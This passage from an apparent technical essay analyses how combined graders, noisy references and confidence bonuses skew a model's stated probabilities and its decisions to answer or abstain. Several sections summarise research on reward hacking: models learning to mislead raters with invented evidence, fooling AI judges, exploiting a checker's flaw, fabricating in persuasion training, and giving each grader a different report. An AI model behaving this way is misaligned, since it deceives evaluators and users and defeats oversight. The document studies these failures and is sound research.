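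The same effect occurs with quantiles. Suppose one grader rewards the median and another rewards a cautious figure, the time by which the stone has a 90% chance of having passed. The standard score for a quantile at level α penalizes a report by α for each unit it is too low and by 1 − α for each unit it is too high, so the expected penalty changes at the rate F(x) − α as the report x increases. If the graders have equal weight, the best report satisfies F(x) = 0.7, which is the time by which the stone has a 70% chance of having passed. This is about 1.2 weeks, whereas the median is 0.69 weeks and the cautious figure is 2.3 weeks.

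These conflicts depend on the shape of the belief. If the belief is symmetric, its mean and median are the same, and reporting that value gives the best expected score under the sum of squared and absolute error. A developer who tests a combined score only on symmetric beliefs would not see the conflict.

### Is the compromise untruthful?

The sum of squared and absolute error is itself strictly consistent for a summary, the number that solves the condition above. The correct value of that summary is 0.905 weeks, though nobody asked for it. Whether reporting 0.905 is truthful depends on what the patient asked. If the patient asked for the average time, 0.905 is untruthful as defined here, because the model's average is 1. If the patient asked for "your best estimate", they didn't request a particular summary, so it is harder to call 0.905 untruthful.

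Vague requests are common even among professionals. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observed that people who ask for a forecast rarely define "best", so some forecasters may report means, others medians and others another quantile. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes the same problem with daily maximum temperatures at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Forecasters had to supply a single number, but the bureau had no policy on which summary it should be or how to score it.

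A team at the bureau chose a loss to match what the public seemed to mind. The team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, which rules out absolute error. They also preferred an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, which rules out squared error. They chose *Huber loss*, which grows with the square of the error up to a threshold, here 3°C, and linearly above it. The best report under Huber loss is a compromise between the median and the mean. For an exponential belief with mean 1 and a threshold of 0.6, it is about 0.75.

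The bureau chose its compromise deliberately and could tell people what the number meant. A compromise that results from the weights on a panel of graders comes without that explanation, and a reader can't recover the original belief from the reported number. A report of 0.905 weeks could come from the exponential belief above or from a symmetric belief with a mean of 0.905, and these imply very different chances of a long wait.

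Gneiting recommends either telling the forecaster the score in advance or naming a summary, such as the mean, and using a score that is consistent for it. When several graders train a model, only the second option protects the reader, and only if every grader follows it. Asking for the mean in the prompt does not change the incentive if half the reward still comes from absolute error, which favors the median.

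The conflict also disappears if the agent can report the mean and the median separately, with each grader scoring its own number. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, study reports that contain several numbers tied together. In a Poisson distribution, for example, a single parameter sets both the mean and the variance. Suppose the agent's belief has a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, so that the average of the squared outcome is 10. The agent would report a parameter of 2 if scored only on the mean, and about 2.7 if scored only on the average square. If it is scored on both, the weights determine where the report falls between 2 and 2.7, and the implied variance falls in the same range, far below 6. In most of their simulations, setting one of the weights to zero gave the most accurate estimate of the quantity of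 interest, so equal weights are not a safe default.

### Answering or declining

The decision to answer or say "I don't know" is also a summary of a belief, and a very coarse one. It shows only whether the agent's chance of being right is above some threshold. Graders with different penalties for errors set different thresholds. (Scores are again rewards from here on, so higher is better.)

Let grader i give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −cᵢ for a wrong answer. If the agent's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)cᵢ, which is positive when p exceeds cᵢ/(1 + cᵢ). If the weights add up to 1 and c is the weighted mean of the penalties, the expected total is p − (1 − p)c, and the agent should answer when

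p > c/(1 + c).

A grader with no penalty for wrong answers always favors guessing, while one with a penalty of 3 favors answering only when the model is more than 75% confident. If the two graders have equal weight, the mean penalty is 1.5 and the confidence threshold for answering is 60%. A model that is 70% sure of its diagnosis should therefore give it, even though it should decline under the stricter grader alone. If nine graders have no penalty and one has a penalty of 3, again with equal weights, the mean penalty is 0.3 and the threshold falls to 23%.

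Developers can also express the same preference as a credit for declining. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining t, so answering is again worthwhile when p exceeds t. A penalty of 3 and a credit of 0.75 are interchangeable for one grader but not for a panel. With credits, the panel's combined threshold is the weighted average of the graders' thresholds. Penalties weight the graders differently, because each penalty score is the credit score minus t, divided by 1 − t. Dividing by 1 − t doesn't change one grader's best report, but when scores are added it quadruples the influence of a grader with a penalty of 3.

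| Graders, equally weighted | Their own thresholds | Combined, using penalties | Combined, using credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with no penalty, one with 3 | 0%, 75% | 60% | 37.5% |
| Nine with no penalty, one with 3 | 0%, 75% | 23% | 7.5% |
| Nine with no penalty, one with 100 | 0%, 99% | 91% | 9.9% |

The penalty of 100 comes from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which proposes training models with this three-way reward and suggests penalties of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. One grader that strict can outweigh nine lenient ones on the penalty scale but has little effect on the credit scale.

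### The proposal to state the threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most graders don't penalize them. They prove that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", then declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. Some possible answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than declining.

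Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses out of 10, and under its instructions a fair answer containing false claims could still get a higher rating than an honest "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. In the nine-to-one case above, for example, one strict test among ten raises the threshold from 0% to only 23%, assuming the model can't tell which test a question comes from.

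*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version the team published in *Nature* in 2026, includes a later experiment that shows how small a penalty can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but GPT-5-mini scores higher with any penalty above about 0.08 points per error.

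Kalai and colleagues want each question in the main benchmarks to include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, along with the penalty for errors, t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. Stating the threshold lets a model adjust its caution to each question and do well on all of them, whereas a hidden threshold forces it to settle on one level of caution, which will suit some graders and not others.

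The fix works only if every grader applies the stated threshold. Suppose a prompt states 90% and the benchmark applies the matching penalty of 9, but half the weight in training goes to a reward model that doesn't penalize errors. The mean penalty is then 4.5, so the model being trained should answer whenever it is more than 82% sure. It would learn to treat "90%" as 82%.

Kalai and colleagues raise several objections themselves. Dividing responses into correct, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't account for how serious an error is, or for responses that hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask a question. They call this a "false trichotomy" but consider it better than a false dichotomy. In the kidney-stone case, "probably a stone, about 70%" is more useful to a doctor than a flat diagnosis or a refusal. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, because the right penalty depends on the user and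 the application. The *Nature* version adds that people rarely state a threshold when they use a model, so a benchmark that always states one measures behavior in an unusual setting. This last objection seems the most serious for everyday use, where the model must choose how cautious to be without being told.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The proposal can change how models answer only if they can act on the threshold. In the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on SimpleQA with stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and all four declined more often as the threshold rose. Under a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

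The team also tried a safeguard in which the model writes two answers and declines to answer if they are inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 when it was graded on accuracy with no stated rule, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 when it was graded with a stated penalty of 1. A developer who selects methods by accuracy would therefore reject a safeguard that a developer using stated penalties would adopt.

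Other tests have found a weaker response. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models given penalties from 0 to 100 mostly failed to use their confidence sensibly when deciding whether to answer, even when their stated confidence was informative. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models did decline more often as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. With no threshold, Gemma 27B tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. *I-CALM* (2026) found that the reward for declining affected models' choices far more than the penalty for errors did, although an ideal agent would make the same choices under equivalent scores.

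The most detailed test, Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), covered 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share of questions they declined by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points. An evaluator who looked only at the 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

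Low confidence could explain the flat 91%. A model that gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should decline at all three thresholds, and these models were often wrong when forced to answer. But without the extra line, some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed belief. Models declined at one threshold and answered at a higher one on up to 40% of questions, depending on the model. When Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so that the models only had to compare two numbers, their decisions still hardly depended on the threshold. The evidence covers short factual questions and mostly one wording of the rule. The frontier models in the *Nature* test were more responsive.

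Moon also tried to train the behavior into one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, using prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at 75%.

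Applying the threshold outside the model was more dependable. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was true, converted that judgment into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer below the threshold. Across the 12 models, this method let through 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at 50%, but its advantage at the higher thresholds was small or uncertain. The results also depended on which questions were used for the conversion. When Moon set the probabilities with one trivia dataset and tested them on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than declining every question.

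## Graders that judge against different versions of the truth

The graders in the last section rewarded different summaries, but they all scored the report against the same outcome. Real graders often use different *references*, meaning whatever each one treats as the truth. In the kidney-stone case, the answer key might come from a scan, while a human rater goes by the symptoms alone.

### An average of the references

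Let qᵢ be the probability, as the agent sees it, that grader i's reference is yes. The expected score from that grader has the same form as before, with qᵢ in place of the belief p:

Gᵢ(r) + Gᵢ′(r)(qᵢ − r).

As the report r moves, this changes at the rate Gᵢ″(r)(qᵢ − r), so each grader pulls the report towards its own reference. At the best report the weighted pulls cancel out, which gives

r = Σ wᵢ Gᵢ″(r) qᵢ / Σ wᵢ Gᵢ″(r).

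The best report r is an average of the graders' references, with each reference counted in proportion to its grader's weight times the curvature of that grader's scoring rule. The curvature can depend on r, so finding r often requires a numerical solution.

Suppose the references are 0.9 and 0.5 and the graders have equal weight. If both use the same strictly proper rule, the curvatures cancel and the best report is 0.70. *On the Centroids of Symmetrized Bregman Divergences* (2007) proves the general result for the family of distances behind these rules. If the first grader uses the Brier score and the second the logarithmic score, the best report is about 0.63, because the logarithmic score has roughly twice the curvature of the Brier score at that point. If they swap rules, it is about 0.80. Two teams could therefore agree on equal weights and still get very different reports because their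 graders use different rules. When the graders shared an outcome, neither the weights nor the curvature affected the best report.

The agent's belief doesn't appear in the formula and matters only because it helps the agent predict the references. Suppose the agent believes there is an 80% chance of a stone. The lenient first grader's reference is yes for every patient with a stone and half of those without one, so q₁ = 0.9. The strict second grader's reference is yes for 60% of patients with a stone and 10% of those without one, so q₂ = 0.5. If both graders use the same rule, the best report for any belief p is 0.3 + 0.5p. The agent should therefore report 70% if it believes 80%, and 40% if it believes 20%. The best report is truthful only when the belief is exactly 60%.

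A reader who knew these error rates could infer the agent's belief from its report, but not if every grader uses a fixed estimate. For example, a judge model that gives every patient with these symptoms a 90% chance of a stone uses 0.9 as its reference, regardless of what the agent has noticed about a particular patient.

### When only one answer can win

If the report is a named diagnosis and each grader gives a point only for matching its reference, the agent can't compromise between the references. An answer's expected total score is the sum, over graders, of each grader's weight times the probability that its reference is that answer. The agent gives the answer with the highest expected total.

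Suppose the key's reference is certainly a stone and the rater's is certainly a pulled muscle. If the key has weight 0.51 and the rater 0.49, the agent always answers "stone", and if the weights are reversed, it always answers "pulled muscle". If the agent instead reported a probability of a stone, scored with the Brier rule, the same change in weights would move its report only from 0.51 to 0.49. Mixing the two answers doesn't help, because sometimes giving the lower-scoring one lowers the average score. A penalty for drifting from the starting model turns the jump between answers into a slope, which is steep if the penalty is small.

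The winner can even be an answer that is not the most likely one under either grader's reference. Suppose one grader's reference gives a stone probability 0.50, an infection 0.45 and a pulled muscle 0.05, while the other's swaps the probabilities for the stone and the pulled muscle. With equal weights, "infection" has an expected score of 0.45 and the other two answers have 0.275 each.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) observed a similar jump with a single judge. They trained two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and declining scored 0.5, so answering was the better choice only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept. One judge accepted 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, below the 50% threshold,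 and 54% of its correct answers about present-day capitals, just above it. After training, Llama declined to give 89% of the former-state capitals it had known, but only 5% of the present-day ones.

Yue and Vance had made the judge strict enough to teach caution, and at that setting it accepted only answers it scored above 98%. It therefore rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right. Llama could still produce most of the answers it withheld. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" in runs with another judge, it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had been refusing. By the definition used here, those refusals were untruthful.

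A few verdicts were enough to cause this. Among its 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states. In one test, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those twelve by hand and kept the grader as lenient overall as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of new questions about former states when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them.

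The conflict disappears if the graders judge answers against the agent's own belief. Yue and Vance also rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and for declining when those samples disagreed. On new questions, this did about as well as training with the answer key, and the models still gave roughly nine in ten of the former-state capitals they knew. Such a reward can't correct a mistaken belief, but that mattered little in this experiment, because graders with the right answers corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions.

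### Raters who can be persuaded

The formula assumes that the references are fixed before the agent answers. But a rater who reads the answer may be swayed by it, so the report can change the reference it is scored against. Suppose a rater would judge "stone" with probability 0.7 unaided, but moves a third of the way towards whatever probability the agent reports. A report of 0.9 raises the rater's probability to about 0.77. Under the Brier score, the agent's expected score is then −0.197, the highest it can get, compared with −0.21 for reporting 0.7. The more confident report scores better because it makes the rater's verdict easier to predict. If the rater moves 40% of the way, the best report is a probability of 1.

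The best-known experiment on persuaded raters is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model with a reward that imitates human judgments. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, a proxy for how people check code. The team then recruited 45 people to judge the results, allowing 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program.

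| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed after training, but they supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote tangled, incorrect programs that still passed the raters' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

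The raters also stated their confidence, but these figures are poor evidence of how sure they were. When judging programs, a rater who claimed full confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. A rater who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and one who was unsure earned $2. A rater who wanted the highest expected pay would therefore always claim to be certain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the payments were not a proper scoring rule.

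Later work has weakened the main result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model never received the passage. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with a newer policy model, some room for reasoning, and the full passage for both the policy model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended the limits as realistic, arguing that human raters often can't check everything either.

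Both results fit the theory. If a reward model isn't given the passage, its reference can't depend on what the passage says, so a persuasive argument scores higher than a correct answer. When the model is given the passage, it rewards correct answers. The 2024 figures are therefore better evidence about graders that can't check an answer than about RLHF in general.

More recent experiments have found similar effects with AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models on school mathematics, using judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the judges accepted a growing share of answers in every pairing where Wang recorded acceptance. With one small judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, yet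 by the end the judge accepted nearly all of its answers. Stronger judges were harder to fool, but one still accepted a fluent solution in which every step was right except the last sum, which gave 31 instead of 41. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but made no clear difference to the smaller one.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to play a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to show a simulated judge. Rewarding convictions often increased fabrication and misrepresentation. Penalizing these tactics suppressed many of them, and the model could still move the judge towards conviction. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised evaluators' ratings but also made unverified claims and three other kinds of misleading language more frequent.

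### Repairing a reference with known errors

If a developer knows how often a reference is wrong, it is possible to correct the score exactly, on average. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give the method. Let a be the probability that the reference is no when the patient has a stone, and b the probability that it is yes when the patient doesn't. For any strictly proper rule S, the *surrogate score* is

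[(1 − b) S(r, 1) − a S(r, 0)] / (1 − a − b) if the reference is yes, and

[(1 − a) S(r, 0) − b S(r, 1)] / (1 − a − b) if it is no.

If the patient has a stone, the reference is yes with probability 1 − a and no with probability a. Averaging the two scores with these probabilities cancels the S(r, 0) terms and leaves S(r, 1). If the patient has no stone, a similar calculation gives S(r, 0). The agent's expected score is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect reference.

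For example, suppose the scan misses 20% of stones and reports a stone in 10% of patients who have none, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. An agent that believes the probability of a stone is 0.7 expects a positive scan with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59. The agent does best to report 0.59 if an ordinary Brier score compares its report with the scan, but 0.7 under the surrogate score.

| Report | Brier score against the truth | Brier score against the scan | Surrogate score against the scan |
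|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | −0.222 | −0.242 | −0.222 |
| 0.70 | −0.210 | −0.254 | −0.210 |
| 0.90 | −0.250 | −0.338 | −0.250 |

The same correction works for a panel if the developer adjusts each grader's score using that grader's own error rates. Every expected score then depends on the true outcome again, so the proof about adding proper rules applies and the weights no longer affect the best report. In the earlier example with a lenient and a strict grader, an agent with a belief of 80% would again report 80%.

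The correction makes individual scores noisier, multiplying their variance by 1/(1 − a − b)², which is about 2 for this scan but 25 for a reference that is wrong 40% of the time in each direction. If a + b = 1, the reference carries no information about the patient and no correction is possible. For questions with more than two answers, the developer needs a full table of how often the reference gives each possible answer for each true one. Liu and colleagues also require that, given the true outcome, the reference's errors be independent of what the agent knows. If the agent can tell that this patient's stone is too small for the scan to find, the surrogate score no longer makes the truthful report best.

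### When the error rates are unknown or change

If a developer uses the wrong rates, the correction introduces a distortion of its own. Write a′ and b′ for the assumed rates and q for the actual probability that the reference is yes. The best report is then

r = (q − b′) / (1 − a′ − b′),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. If the developer thinks the scan misses 30% of stones instead of 20%, an agent with a belief of 0.7 should report about 0.82, and one with a belief of 0.9 should report certainty.

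Liu and colleagues show how to estimate the rates without knowing the truth, from how often people's forecasts agree. The method requires many similar questions, at least three forecasts on each, and knowing which outcome is more common. In nine of 14 sets of human forecasts, the correlation between the estimated and true scores was above 0.8. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a test of the method on forecasts about scientific claims.

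However, the estimate relies on the forecasters' errors being independent, and AI judges often make the same mistakes. In Yue and Vance's experiments, training on a majority vote of five judges still led the models to refuse at least 85% of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they knew. An estimate based on agreement would count such a shared doubt as the truth.

A more basic difficulty is that one pair of error rates may not describe a grader. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a property of the answer, such as its format. Random errors are fairly harmless when the reward is only for being right. If the grader rejects correct answers at rate a and accepts wrong ones at rate b, a correct answer earns 1 − a − b more on average than a wrong one. As long as this difference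 is positive, the errors slow training but don't change which answer is best. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when the difference is zero or negative, more training doesn't help and can make the model worse. Stated probabilities are more vulnerable, since even random errors moved the best report from 0.7 to 0.59.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite one that scored 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another model, however, collapsed at 30%. Systematic errors can do far more damage because a model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

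Training can also change the error rates, because the policy moves towards answers that fool the grader. In Wang's experiments with the smaller model, the share of wrong answers that the strongest judge accepted rose from 16% to 47%. With a weaker judge it rose from 45% to 99%, so that judge accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. A correction based on the rates before training would have been badly out of date by the end. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measures reward hacking by this kind of decline in a judge's accuracy.

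The training record doesn't reveal the problem either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Its verdicts would be identical if every answer it accepted were correct, so the verdicts alone can't show whether any accepted answers are wrong. The paper proves that no adjustment based only on the verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. In its experiments, including one with a language model, auditing some of the accepted answers against the truth and using the results to correct the training reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy. Because the errors shift as the policy learns, a developer who relies on a surrogate score would need to repeat these audits throughout training.

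## Graders that reward something besides accuracy

A grader can know the right answer and still reward something besides accuracy. In the kidney-stone case, raters might approve more of a model that sounds sure of its diagnosis. Such a grader is no longer proper, so the result about adding proper rules does not apply. But for a simple bonus, we can calculate exactly how far the report moves.

### The size of the bias

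Suppose a grader applies the Brier score and adds a bonus of b × r, so that a higher stated probability of a stone always earns a little more. With a belief of p, the agent's expected score is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + br.

This changes at the rate −2(r − p) + b as the report rises, so the best report is

r = p + b/2.

With b = 0.4, an agent with a belief of 0.7 reports 0.9. It loses 0.04 points of expected Brier score by exaggerating and gains 0.08 points of bonus.

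Averaging the Brier score with the linear score also turned 0.7 into 0.9, but that average exaggerates whichever way the agent already leans, so a belief of 0.3 becomes a report of 0.1. The bonus instead pushes reports upwards, so the same belief becomes a report of 0.5. A reader who knows b can recover the belief by subtracting b/2, unless the report is 1. Since reports can't exceed 1, every belief from 0.8 upwards produces that same report.

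For other proper rules the formula is r = p + b/G″(r), so here too a rule with more curvature limits the damage.

If several graders use the Brier score with different bonuses, the best report is the belief plus half the weighted average of the bonuses. Equal and opposite bonuses cancel if the graders have equal weights. For example, one grader might reward a confident diagnosis, with b = 0.4, and another might reward caution, with b = −0.4. Neither is proper, but with equal weights their sum is strictly proper, so an agent whose belief is 0.7 reports 0.7. If the weights are 60/40 in favor of the grader that rewards confidence, the average bonus is 0.08 and the agent reports 0.74.

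Some graders don't check accuracy. Suppose a grader whose score is r has a share w of the total weight, and the rest goes to a Brier score. The bias is w/(2(1 − w)). With w = 0.1, a belief of 0.7 becomes a report of about 0.76. With w = 0.3, it becomes about 0.91. Tripling the weight nearly quadruples the bias because it increases the reward for a higher report and also reduces the weight on accuracy.

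### One speaker, two audiences

Economists found the same kind of cancellation in a setting without scoring rules. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a speaker with private information will be honest to two listeners with different interests. A company, for instance, wants a bond-rating agency to believe its profits are high and a trade union to believe they are low.

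In their model the world is in state 1 or state 2, and only the speaker knows which. Each audience chooses action 1 or action 2 and gains only if its action matches the state, so both audiences want the truth. The speaker earns v₁ if the first audience correctly chooses action 1, v₂ if it correctly chooses action 2, and 0 if it chooses wrongly. The corresponding payoffs from the second audience are w₁ and w₂. Any of the four payoffs can be negative, in which case the speaker does better when that audience chooses wrongly in that state. Talk is "cheap", meaning that sending a message doesn't itself change the speaker's payoff and nobody can verify what the message says.

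Suppose the first audience believes whatever it hears. In state 1 the truth earns the speaker v₁ and a lie earns 0, and in state 2 the truth earns v₂ and a lie earns 0. The speaker is therefore willing to be honest in private with the first audience only if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero. The same goes for w₁ and w₂ with the second audience. If the speaker has to make one public statement to both, the payoffs add up, and honesty requires

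v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

Farrell and Gibbons's Proposition 1 follows. If the speaker would be honest with each audience in private, all four payoffs are at least zero, so both sums are too, and the speaker will also be honest in public. The same argument shows that a sum of proper rules is proper. The reverse does not hold, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative.

The table shows the five possible cases, using payoffs from the experiment in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010). Each pair of numbers shows how much the speaker gains by telling the truth instead of lying, first in state 1 and then in state 2.

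| Case | First audience (v₁, v₂) | Second audience (w₁, w₂) | Sum | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10, 10 | 25, 25 | 35, 35 | Both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 25, 25 | −15, −15 | 10, 10 | First only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | −10, 20 | 20, −10 | 10, 10 | Neither | Yes |
| Subversion | 10, 10 | −15, −15 | −5, −5 | First only | No |
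| No communication | −15, −15 | −20, −20 | −35, −35 | Neither | No |

In one-sided discipline, the speaker has so much to gain from honesty with the first audience that the second benefits too. Subversion has the same structure, but the gain is smaller, and the second audience's presence prevents honest communication with the first. Farrell and Gibbons suggest letters of recommendation as an example, since a writer may be less frank if the candidate will read the letter.

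Mutual discipline is similar to having two bonuses that cancel. In private, the speaker would always tell the first audience "state 2" and the second audience "state 1", so neither has reason to listen. A single public statement can't do both, and the speaker does better by telling the truth than by telling either lie. The company facing the bond-rater and the union may be in this position.

Even then, the speaker may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, without any information, the first audience would choose action 2 and the second would choose action 1. With the mutual-discipline payoffs, an honest speaker earns 10 in either state, but one who reveals nothing earns 20, because in each state the only audience that chooses correctly is the one the speaker wants to choose correctly. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If each would stay in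 the hope of getting it, the boss keeps both by not telling them who will.

### Where graders differ from audiences

The analogy is loose in one important respect, because a fixed grader does not adapt as an audience does. An audience that expects lies stops listening, which removes the speaker's reason to lie but also means that no information gets through. A fixed grader gives the same bonus for a confident diagnosis on the thousandth answer as on the first, so the agent keeps collecting it. The bias formula predicts a slanted report that still contains information, whereas Farrell and Gibbons predict a message that means nothing.

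*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) shows the contrast more clearly with a continuous version of the model. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each listener picks a number. The speaker wants both numbers to equal the state, while each listener prefers a number that differs from the state by a fixed bias. With quadratic payoffs, a speaker who talks in public behaves as if facing a single listener whose bias is the average of the two. If the biases are −½ and +½, the average is zero and the speaker can reveal the state exactly in public, though neither listener could learn anything in private. If they are 0 and ½, the average is ¼, so public talk conveys no information, though the first listener could learn the state exactly in private.

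The same averaging rule applies when the graders are fixed, but the collapse does not occur. Two Brier graders with bonuses of 0 and 0.5 would move the report up by 0.125, and a reader who knew the bonuses could correct for that over most of the scale. The grader is no longer fixed if developers retrain a reward model on people's reactions to the current policy. People who have learned to discount a model's confidence will reward that confidence less, so the grader will start to behave like an audience.

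### Do people behave this way?

Battaglini and Makarov tested the theory on 48 Princeton students in four sessions. In each round, the sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and then sent "Heads" or "Tails". The students first played 18 rounds with one receiver and then 20 rounds in which two receivers got the same message. Partners and roles changed at random every round, and players earned a dollar for every 25 points. Each two-receiver game combined two of the one-receiver games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a receiver.

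The table gives the share of messages that were true. The theory predicts 100% where honesty is rewarded and 50% where messages should carry no information.

| Case | In private, first receiver | In private, second receiver | In public | Prediction in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 100% |
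| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 50% |

Each public game can be compared with its two private games, which gives ten comparisons. In all ten, the senders' honesty rose, fell or showed no significant change, as predicted. Mutual discipline had the largest effect. In subversion, honesty fell significantly from its level with the first receiver, but the senders remained much more truthful than a purely self-interested player would be.

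The receivers matched the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. In the mutual-discipline game, one receiver's trust rose as predicted, but not significantly. The other failure was in one-sided discipline, where the second receiver acted on the message only 17% of the time although it was true 92% of the time. These players seem to have considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other receiver. Such mistakes became less common with practice.

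The senders' results matter more for AI training, because the policy is in the sender's position and a fixed grader doesn't decide whom to trust. The experiment suggests that people respond to the sum of their incentives when one message serves two listeners, but it doesn't show that training would lead a policy to do the same.

### When the agent can tell who is reading

Mutual discipline works only if both graders get the same report. An agent that can tell which grader will read its answer can give each a different report, as in the private case. With bonuses of 0.4 and −0.4 and a belief of 0.7, it reports 0.9 to the grader that rewards confidence and 0.5 to the one that rewards caution. The two reports average 0.7, but neither grader receives a truthful report.

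Hiding the grader's identity doesn't always help every reader. If the bonuses are 0 and 0.4, an agent that can't tell the graders apart reports 0.8 to both. An agent that can tell them apart reports the true value, 0.7, to the first and 0.9 to the second, so hiding the grader's identity helps the second reader but hurts the first.

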